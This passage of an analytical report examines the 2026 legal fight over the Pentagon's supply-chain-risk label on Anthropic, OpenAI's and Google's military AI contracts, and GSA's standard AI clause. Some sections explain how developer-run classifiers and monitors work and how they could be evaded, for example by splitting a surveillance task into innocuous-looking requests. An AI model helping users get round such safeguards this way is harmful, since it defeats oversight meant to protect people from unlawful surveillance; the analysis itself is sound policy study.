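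The majority is probably right about this dependence. In the economics of hold-up, it gives a developer some bargaining power after delivery. But the Pentagon depends in the same way on OpenAI, Google and every other supplier of models, all of which train their products to refuse some requests. The need for updates therefore can't explain by itself why Anthropic is a risk and the others are not. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. That explanation depends on the company's attitude, which Lin had considered an inadequate basis for a designation.

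The majority also relied on evidence specific to Anthropic, namely Claude's refusals of government requests and the quarrel over an overseas operation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the only refusals that Lin's order describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation.

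Katsas gave the Pentagon wide latitude to decide how much evidence was enough. Reuters quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Some deference is reasonable, because a failure in combat could kill people, while an unnecessary designation costs one company money. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

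Anthropic's free-speech claim failed because the majority saw no link between its speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and it acted only after Anthropic's final refusal on 26 February. Katsas wrote that rhetoric such as Hegseth's insults is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

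Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. She also warned that, under the majority's rule, a company that takes over Anthropic's work must accept the Pentagon's terms or risk exclusion itself. That company would also know that the Pentagon had already carried out the threat once.

### Why both rulings can stand

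The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different statutes. One covers adversaries who subvert systems, and the other covers anyone who manipulates a product, so the same conduct can fall under the second but not the first. The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin considered a package that included the president's order and the contractor ban, while the D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. One could consistently conclude that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term and that the government added the wider penalties to punish criticism.

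The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both judges were interpreting much the same events. Lin read Hegseth's announcement of 27 February as punishment of a company for its "rhetoric" and "ideology", while Katsas read it as a rudely expressed complaint about a contract. Hegseth's demand for access for every lawful purpose gives Katsas's reading some support, but a purely contractual dispute would not explain why Hegseth tried to stop Anthropic from doing business with companies that had no part in it.

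They also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin held that it should, because the Pentagon had shown no urgency and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it could alter a deployed model. Section 4713 also normally requires notice before an exclusion, but it lets an agency head delay that notice for an urgent national security interest. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision.

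The combined effect is that the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude on covered military contracts, but Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and to defense contractors for their other work.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling.

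Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Granting it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges suspended it. The losing side can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

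In April, the government appealed against a preliminary injunction that Lin had issued in California on 26 March. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government can also appeal against her August decision, so neither ruling is final.

### How much the retaliation cost

Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026, many times the $200 million ceiling on its two-year agreement with the Pentagon. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Most of the threatened loss was therefore in G, from customers who had no say in the dispute.

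But Anthropic's total revenue grew over the same months, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The growth rates in that article imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, or about $33 billion over nine months. A loss of $2 billion would be about 6 per cent of that.

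The government cited reports of this growth as evidence that Anthropic had not suffered. Lin gave them little weight, because her injunction had suspended most of the measures since March. Revenue might also have grown even faster without the measures. According to Reuters, Anthropic claims the designation cost it billions in lost business.

The one measure that remained in force was the § 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend in April. The court described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic then more than doubled its quarterly revenue while excluded from Pentagon work. A developer of its size, with most of its customers elsewhere, can therefore probably survive an exclusion, but a smaller company that sells mainly to the military might not.

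### What the next supplier can expect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon directly and $300 million from contractors who use its model in Pentagon work. It earns another $2 billion from civilian agencies and from those contractors' other business. It values a usage restriction at $250 million a year.

If the Pentagon can only stop buying, r is 100 and G is zero. The developer keeps the restriction because it is worth 250, more than the 100 the developer would lose. If the Pentagon can also exclude the developer from contractors' military work, as the D.C. Circuit allowed, G rises to 300 and the total loss of 400 is more than the restriction is worth. The developer would then keep the restriction only if it thought the chance of exclusion was below one half. With every measure used against Anthropic in force for a year, G would be 2,300,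 and even a small chance of that would matter.

Lin's ruling makes the largest of these losses less likely to occur or to last long. She issued her injunction 27 days after the announcements, and if another court acted as quickly, a developer would lose roughly $150 million of the $2 billion. But another judge might take longer, and customers who have moved to a rival may not return.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably matters more for the next dispute, because the government chooses which statute to use. An agency that wants to exclude a supplier can avoid Lin's reading of § 3252 by relying on § 4713 alone. The supplier must then sue in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority's reading applies unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling broadens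 what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Keeping quiet might help a supplier avoid provoking officials, but it would offer little legal protection. Lin's finding of retaliation depended on Anthropic's public statements, so a company that refused in private would have a weaker free-speech claim. In the D.C. Circuit, the refusal itself was enough to justify exclusion.

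The majority found that Anthropic had too much influence over Claude through training and updates, even though it had no access to the model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A developer that runs its own filters and monitors for a military customer has more control than Anthropic had, and so a better chance of detecting and stopping a forbidden use. Under the majority's reasoning, that control would also give the Pentagon a stronger argument for excluding the developer in a dispute.

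## OpenAI and other suppliers: any lawful use with developer-run safeguards

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. It accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it kept control of the filters and monitors between its models and their users. It therefore gave up the contractual right to forbid a lawful use but may still be able to block one with these safeguards.

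OpenAI names three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's bans.

### Two days of talks, then an amendment

According to thezvi, OpenAI and the Pentagon began negotiating on Wednesday 25 February and signed on Friday. The Pentagon was arranging a replacement for Claude while still bargaining with Anthropic, which gave it a better alternative if those talks failed. Tillipman recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

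Critics quickly noticed that the first version said little about data the government can buy. Fortune (2026) describes the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data as murky. Under an "any lawful use" standard, the buyer's lawyers are the first to decide whether such analysis is legal.

Altman went back to the Pentagon, and OpenAI published additional wording on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not signed it. Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, including the user boycott and the employees' letter, rather than to any legal review.

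OpenAI got better terms after signing, whereas in the theory of hold-up it is the buyer who demands them. One likely reason is that OpenAI had not yet delivered anything. The Pentagon had just broken with its only working supplier on classified networks, and Axios reported that the new deal was also in danger unless the parties dealt with the surveillance problem. Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi, found it confusing that the Pentagon would accept this wording after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar.

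### What the published clauses forbid

OpenAI has released only part of the agreement. Most of the limits in it refer to rules that already bind the Pentagon, so the table also shows who can change those rules.

| Subject | Limit in the published wording | Who can change the underlying rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Congress, or the Pentagon for its own policy |
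| High-stakes decisions | The model may not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Congress, or the Pentagon for its own policy |
| Intelligence work | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing surveillance law | Congress, the president for executive orders, and the Pentagon for its directives |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only what the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | Congress |
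| Domestic surveillance (added in March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data | For purchased data, the limit comes mainly from the contract |

The first four limits add little to the law. The contract requires human control over a weapon only if Pentagon policy already does. The clause also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but only for its requirement of "rigorous verification, validation, and testing", which is a condition for fielding a weapon, not a ban. The intelligence clause is weaker than it looks, because a modest internal rule might make monitoring "constrained", and information that data brokers sell to anyone might not count as "private".

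The March addition goes further, because a ban on using purchased data would prohibit something the law allows. It is also close to what the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic days earlier, if thezvi is right about why their talks failed.

In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, imagines how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would get around the new wording. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which defines surveillance as using a device to acquire the contents of communications. The lawyer could argue that searching a purchased database isn't surveillance under that definition, and that a single search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a particular street on 2 March isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because those words suggest something that continues over time. Carson also thinks the odd phrase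 "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" may be weaker than a plain prohibition.

The FISA argument seems the weakest of these, because the clause expressly covers "commercially acquired" information, and a court would hesitate to adopt a reading that gave those words no effect. The argument about single searches is harder to answer. Carson himself considers the amendment an improvement if the Pentagon applies it in good faith.

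Tillipman is more worried about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign company's finances and the answer includes profiles of several Americans who deal with it. The Pentagon could say it never meant to monitor them. She argues that the contract needs either a definition of surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products or a procedure for handling them. Without one, the exception could be broad enough to defeat the rule. The head of a law firm adds, in an informal opinion that thezvi also reproduces, that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence.

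OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two sentences OpenAI published in March contains this exclusion. When The Intercept (2026) asked for the contract language, a spokesperson sent only links to Altman's earlier statements. The exclusion may well be binding, but it restricts which offices may use the model, not what they may do with it, so another part of the Pentagon could run the same search.

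### Who interprets the terms

Tillipman sees the main difference between the two companies' approaches as who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted bans that it could interpret and enforce itself. OpenAI's limits mostly refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets and applies, at least until a court gets involved. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." But he has also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal, and thezvi cannot see how to reconcile the two statements.

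The lawyers whose opinions thezvi collected gave little support to OpenAI's claim that the contract preserves today's law. If Congress widened the government's surveillance powers, "applicable laws" would most naturally mean the new laws. The dated reference to the Pentagon's weapons directive gives the claim some support, more than it has elsewhere in the contract. But the part of the directive that the clause repeats is mainly about testing, so preserving it would offer the least protection.

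The usefulness of OpenAI's claimed right to terminate after a breach depends on undisclosed provisions about notice, time to fix the breach, and disputes. The papers that Biddle obtained show the 27 February terms as an amendment to existing contract paperwork, apparently the July 2025 prototype agreement. That agreement was an "other transaction", so the usual statute on contract disputes doesn't apply, and the parties have only the procedures they negotiated. OpenAI may therefore not have an ordinary contractor's duty to keep working during a dispute, but it also has no automatic right to bring a claim under that statute.

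Termination is a crude remedy. Tillipman points out that it withdraws the technology from every user, after the forbidden use has happened.

### What OpenAI controls

OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements. It runs the models only in the cloud and refuses to supply versions without safety training. It also runs and updates classifiers, programs that examine a model's inputs or outputs and flag or block certain material. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon's staff.

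A filter changes the problem in the worked example. To enforce a contractual ban, a developer has to discover a breach and then decide to punish it, which could hurt the developer badly. A filter blocks the request first, and the buyer has to decide whether to complain. The developer therefore doesn't need to make a credible threat each time someone misuses the model, but it does need to withstand the complaints.

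OpenAI argues that this makes its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's were. According to thezvi, the contrast is misleading because Anthropic also trained its government models to refuse some requests, ran classifiers and embedded engineers with the military. But the later court record partly supports OpenAI, because it shows that the monitor on Anthropic's national security models could not intervene and that Anthropic could not see the monitor's scores. If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests and report back to the company, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had.

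Even so, OpenAI's statement that it can "independently verify" compliance seems too strong. A classifier examines text, which may not reveal the user's purpose. An analyst could ask a model to tidy a table of phone locations, then separately ask it to match device numbers with names. Each request might look ordinary, especially if other software had removed the labels.

The cloud-only rule has a similar gap. OpenAI says its deployment could not power a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on the device itself. But a model in a data centre can rank targets and send the list to people or software elsewhere, much as Claude was reportedly doing through Maven. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the rule makes no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

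The embedded staff could help with both gaps, because they may know what a project is for. The contract papers describe engineers who help government employees install and use the system, and who may work in "warfighting support settings" including combatant commands. OpenAI says its safety researchers are also in the loop. It is unclear whether any of these staff may report a suspected breach to the company's leadership. The government also grants their clearances, which gives it some power over who stays.

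### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Suppose Pentagon lawyers approve a one-off search of purchased location records, and an OpenAI classifier blocks it. The Pentagon could rely on its right to use the model "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI could answer that the same sentence subjects that use to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and that it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman concludes in Washington Technology that which provision would control depends on unpublished language.

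The published clauses don't mention the safety stack. "Full discretion" is OpenAI's description of the arrangement, and the "protocols" in the clause might be the Pentagon's. The "System Oversight" section in the February papers may settle whether OpenAI has that discretion, but it is fully redacted.

A remark by Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, casts some doubt on OpenAI's description. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon's contracts include "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". OpenAI doesn't have full discretion over a mechanism that the Pentagon has to agree to, unless the Pentagon agreed in advance to accept whatever OpenAI chose. Lewin may also have been speaking loosely about a contract that another department negotiated.

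According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon both cared so much about wording because they believed an unqualified "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal for a developer to build filters that deliberately refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. That belief may be mistaken, but if it is right, a filter needs a contractual ban behind it, and the March amendment is more useful than it seems given its loopholes. A classifier that blocks the monitoring of Americans through purchased data would then enforce the contract rather than override it. OpenAI did not negotiate a similar addition for autonomous weapons.

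Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk that a supplier will disable the system during an operation. This explanation fits the contract language better than it fits the technical arrangements. If OpenAI can update its classifiers whenever it likes, a new version could block a request during an operation, which is roughly what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

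### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon tried to limit refusals by contract. In September 2026 The Intercept published a version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. This was three days before OpenAI announced that it was bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and three weeks before the agreement on classified work.

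OpenAI says the published document was an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in what the government had released.

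The lawyer later said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is in no active contract. That denial is narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase, while the spokesman's statement would be true even if the phrase had been in a contract that was later replaced. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a corrected version by early December, so the dispute is unresolved.

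In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the phrase. If OpenAI's account is correct, a developer could refuse such a request in early 2026 and keep the contract. The phrase is ambiguous. A customer might reasonably want fewer mistaken refusals, like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered with Claude. But a contractual target covering all refusals would also discourage the developer from blocking requests that cross its red lines.

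### Google, xAI and the rest

Other suppliers appear to have kept less control over their models. By February 2026, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI accepted the same clause for GenAI.mil but offered the civilian version of ChatGPT with its standard guardrails.

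Google extended its agreement to classified networks on 27 April. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", as The Jerusalem Post reports, and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google may still run these safeguards, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts its duty to help change them with OpenAI's claim to full discretion.

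CGTN (2026), citing The Information, quotes a clause in Google's contract in which the two sides agree that the system is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract. The oversight condition can be read as covering surveillance as well as weapons, which would permit domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. Anthropic's lawyers had objected to a similar use of "appropriate" because the buyer could decide what it meant. The contract also gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions.

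More than 600 Google employees tried to prevent the deal by asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to allow classified use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Google did withdraw in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. A company can therefore still restrict military use by declining a particular project, even after accepting broad terms for its general-purpose models.

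On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the startup Reflection AI, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The list in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) does not include Oracle. The public knows little about the safeguards in most of these deals. Lewin said xAI had accepted the same compromise as OpenAI, with references to existing law and agreed safety mechanisms, but neither side has published the wording.

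Biddle found no "System Oversight" section in The Intercept's released documents on Google and xAI. This is inconclusive because the government had still not produced those companies' contracts for classified networks, where such a section would probably be.

### How several suppliers weaken each one

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. This protects the military against outages and price rises and reduces L, the loss any one developer can impose by leaving.

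How much L falls depends on how ready the alternatives are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best model is worth 100 a year to the Pentagon and the second best is worth 90. If there is no second model, losing the best one costs 100. If the Pentagon would have to spend 60 on testing and installing the second model, the loss is 70. If the second model already runs on the same network and switching to it costs only 5, the loss is 15.

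Suppose a forbidden use is worth 40 to the buyer and has an 80 per cent chance of being detected. The buyer's expected loss from breaking the restriction is 80 with no rival supplier, 56 with a rival that isn't ready, and 12 once the rival is installed. The buyer therefore obeys in the first two cases but not in the third, where the use is worth more than the expected loss. The second supplier is in an even weaker position, because the Pentagon loses hardly anything by dropping a model it uses only as a backup.

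A new supplier's product can take months to be ready for military use. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February. A signed contract with a rival therefore gives the buyer little immediate protection, and a developer's leverage declines gradually as its competitors pass their tests.

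Competition also weakens filters, even effective ones. Suppose a use is worth 40 to the user, but OpenAI's classifier blocks nine out of ten attempts, so an attempt is worth only 4 on average. If another company's model on the same platform will do the job, and the inconvenience of switching takes only 2 off the value of the use, the user still gains 38. The Pentagon can therefore get around the filter without threatening OpenAI or even complaining to it.

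Common limits would prevent this, but developers can't easily negotiate them together. OpenAI believed antitrust law barred it from consulting Anthropic about terms, according to thezvi. OpenAI got around that problem by asking the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms, but this could not stop a competitor from accepting weaker ones. Employees have tried to coordinate instead. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* notes that before OpenAI signed its deal, its staff had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, "We Will Not Be Divided."

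Altman expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted, and assumed it would be xAI. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep using them "even if our safety stack annoys them". In the example above, the Pentagon would put up with filters that cost it 12 a year, because switching would cost 15. If the second-best model improved from 90 to 95, switching would cost only 10, and the Pentagon would leave or insist on changes. On this view, OpenAI's safeguards depend on its lead over models with fewer restrictions.

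### Whether the safeguards will last

There is a good case that OpenAI kept more than it gave up. In the abstract of *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman suggests that OpenAI's control over the system may constrain the government more than the express bans Anthropic wanted. Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting its bans, but a working classifier can block a forbidden request immediately, without a lawsuit or a public dispute. The Pentagon may also find these practical limits easier to accept because the contract no longer forces it to admit that a company can overrule it.

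However, the safeguards seem to last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them. Tillipman interprets Hegseth's January memo as an objection to filters as well as contract terms. Google has already agreed to adjust its settings on request, so the Pentagon can ask OpenAI to do the same. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" also gives the Pentagon a way to treat a developer's control over its model as a supply-chain risk.

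Which account is right depends largely on who wants the forbidden use. With millions of potential users, much of the misuse might come from individuals or single offices acting without leadership's approval. They can't renegotiate OpenAI's contract, and many would not risk leaving a record of blocked requests. Developer-run safeguards would probably stop them much more effectively than written terms, provided the other models on the platform have similar filters.

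If the secretary of defense has approved a use that the filter blocks, however, the Pentagon can ask OpenAI to change the filter, move the work to another supplier, or end the agreement. OpenAI can still refuse to take part, which would leave the Pentagon worse off while OpenAI's models are better than the alternatives. But Anthropic had the same bargaining position in February, and the Pentagon now has more suppliers to turn to.

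## The General Services Administration's standard AI clause

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google negotiated separately with the Pentagon and got different terms. But civilian agencies often order AI through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main catalogue of standing contracts, on terms GSA has already agreed with the supplier. When GSA adds a clause to the schedule, suppliers must accept it or find another way to sell, and agencies no longer have to negotiate the point in each order.

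In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It released a first draft on 6 March, three days after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with the company. The draft would have extended the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard to everyone who buys AI through GSA, but the version in force since 19 October apparently does not.

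### Three versions of the text

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule that spring but postponed the addition and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

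GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. It dropped the broad licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026) and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA issued the final text on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) compares it with the June draft and mentions no change to the licence and no new ban on refusals, so the final text probably keeps the June position on both.

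| Question | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the government use the model for? | "any lawful Government purpose" | Uses "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| May the model refuse a lawful request? | It "must not refuse" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" | No ban on refusals, but the model must be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" | No reported ban on refusals, but the supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions well |
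| Which document prevails in a conflict? | "this clause controls" | The clause's requirements "take precedence over conflicting provisions" in the supplier's terms | The clause prevails over conflicting supplier terms, within limits |
| Who may suspend use? | The government, "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | The government, in the same words | The government, "at any time" |

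The final suspension rule is harsher for suppliers than the one in both drafts, which let the government suspend use of a model until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The final text doesn't require a performance problem, so an agency can stop using a model because it dislikes the supplier's policy.

### Filters and trained refusals

The March ban on refusals would have exempted suppliers from retraining a model or altering its weights. A developer would therefore have had to switch off any separate filter that blocked lawful requests under its own policy, but could have left the model's trained refusals in place. This would have given developers a reason to train into the model any restriction they wanted to keep. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its filters at the Pentagon, but it would have had little discretion over them in a GSA contract on those terms.

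As far as the published comparisons show, the final text has no such rule, but an agency could argue that one sentence gives suppliers a duty to make their models respond. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, the sentence asks suppliers to make a reasonable attempt to build and set up a model so that it will "respond to user prompts" that ask for facts or analysis. The earlier drafts required the model to be truthful *in responding* to such prompts, which assumed that it would answer. GSA probably intended only to soften a demand for truthfulness, and a duty to make reasonable efforts is weak. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Will quotes, thinks the wording leaves an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

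The final clause requires a supplier to notify the government within seven days of a change that materially decreases a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", so GSA does not treat every safeguard as an obstacle. An agency may want to prevent a model from giving users dangerous answers and still object when a developer decides which lawful missions the model will support.

### How much a developer may see

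A developer that runs a model on its own servers can normally inspect suspicious prompts. GSA's data rules restrict such inspection, which lowers p, the chance of detecting a forbidden use, even without an air gap.

The March draft required "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning the supplier's staff could read it only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The government could see a log of each occasion. Suppliers also could not use the data to inform their "strategy, operations or other business decisions". Read literally, this might have stopped a developer from using an agency's prompts as grounds for suspending the agency's access.

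The June draft called for technical controls to keep the supplier's staff from viewing government data in normal operations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, asked in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) whether this ruled out human review for safety or "abuse moderation". The final text lets companies that provide hosting, support, security and similar services access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Checking compliance with the developer's own usage policy is probably not necessary for that purpose.

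The clause may also keep developers from using patterns of use. The final version defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The definition resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a GSA hearing in July. The protection is reasonable because a sudden burst of questions about one company could expose an investigation, but a developer looking for misuse would rely on the same pattern.

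Automatic filters work better under these rules than human review, because they can block a request without anyone reading it. The rules therefore favour OpenAI's approach at the Pentagon over a written ban that staff enforce by reviewing prompts.

### Which developer terms survive

When parts of a commercial GSA contract conflict, the higher-ranked part applies. The schedule of supplies and services ranks first, above the standard federal clauses for commercial products and the supplier's own agreement. Both drafts put the AI clause in that top position. An earlier alert, Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), warned that the March draft would override even licence terms the government had already accepted.

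The final clause prevails over a supplier's conflicting policies, terms of service, click-through agreements and other commercial agreements. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, notes limits on what the clause replaces. One important limit is that it overrides only conflicting terms, so a developer's term survives if an agency can comply with it and still exercise every right the clause grants.

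Suppose an agency orders a model to summarise visa applications, and the developer's policy forbids tracking people's movements. If the June licence wording is kept, this order gives the agency no right to use the model for tracking, so the ban doesn't conflict with the licence and still applies. If the order expressly covers reconstructing applicants' travel, the ban does conflict with the licence, which probably overrides it. The March draft would have overridden the ban in both cases, provided the tracking was lawful.

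Other terms are easier to sort:

- The developer keeps ownership of its base model. Both drafts provided for this, and nothing in the reported changes takes it away.
- A term that lets the developer train new models on an agency's prompts does not survive. Both drafts prohibited this.
- A right to have staff read prompts survives only within the limits on access to government data.
- A right to update the usage policy probably survives for uses outside the order. A new ban on something the agency has already ordered would conflict with its licence.

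The June licence also covered only the model's commercially available features and functions. A developer could therefore argue that an agency gets the same model as other customers, including its usual refusals. That argument would not help if the developer had sold the agency a special version with fewer refusals.

A developer that sells through a contractor may have another protection. Suppose the contractor has promised the developer to enforce a usage ban and has promised the government that GSA's clause will prevail. The clause governs what the contractor owes the government, but it does not cancel the contractor's separate agreement with the developer. The contractor may have to break one of these promises or refuse the order.

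### Objections from suppliers

GSA made the most important change, dropping the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, before the large technology companies' summer comments. The change followed the first round of comments, in which industry pushed back strongly, according to Crowell & Moring. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the draft would undermine President Trump's own AI policy. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, later welcomed the narrower licence.

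By August the main dispute was about responsibility for other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drew more than 75 comments. Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform company to standards for models it does not control. This objection applied to an actual case, since Claude had reached the Pentagon through Palantir, which could not have retrained it to satisfy a government clause.

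Nvidia made the opposite complaint on behalf of developers that publish open models. The June draft could have required them to accept parts of the clause even though they may never see government data or know that an agency is using their model. Microsoft raised similar concerns about open and third-party models. Nvidia also cited a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Google and OpenAI, asked the government to protect open-weight models.

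GSA met some of these objections. Under the final text, contractors must pass the clause's duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's request that obligations "follow the data". Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. They need not pass down the foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data along with the weights. This exception does not cover open-weight models, although they were the subject of the letter.

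The Coalition had objected that no current model could meet the June requirement to "be truthful". Both the Coalition and BSA, a software industry group, asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts. The final text requires reasonable efforts. GSA also extended protection to intellectual property that a supplier develops independently during a contract, as the Coalition had asked, and limited the 72-hour reporting duty to material breaches.

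But GSA kept the clause, which Palantir wanted withdrawn. The Coalition had also asked GSA to let the clause override supplier terms only where those terms concern the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, but the reported final wording is much broader. The Coalition's version would have been the most useful change for a developer with usage restrictions, because a ban on surveillance has little to do with data security and would have survived almost intact.

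### Control rights, sellers and prices

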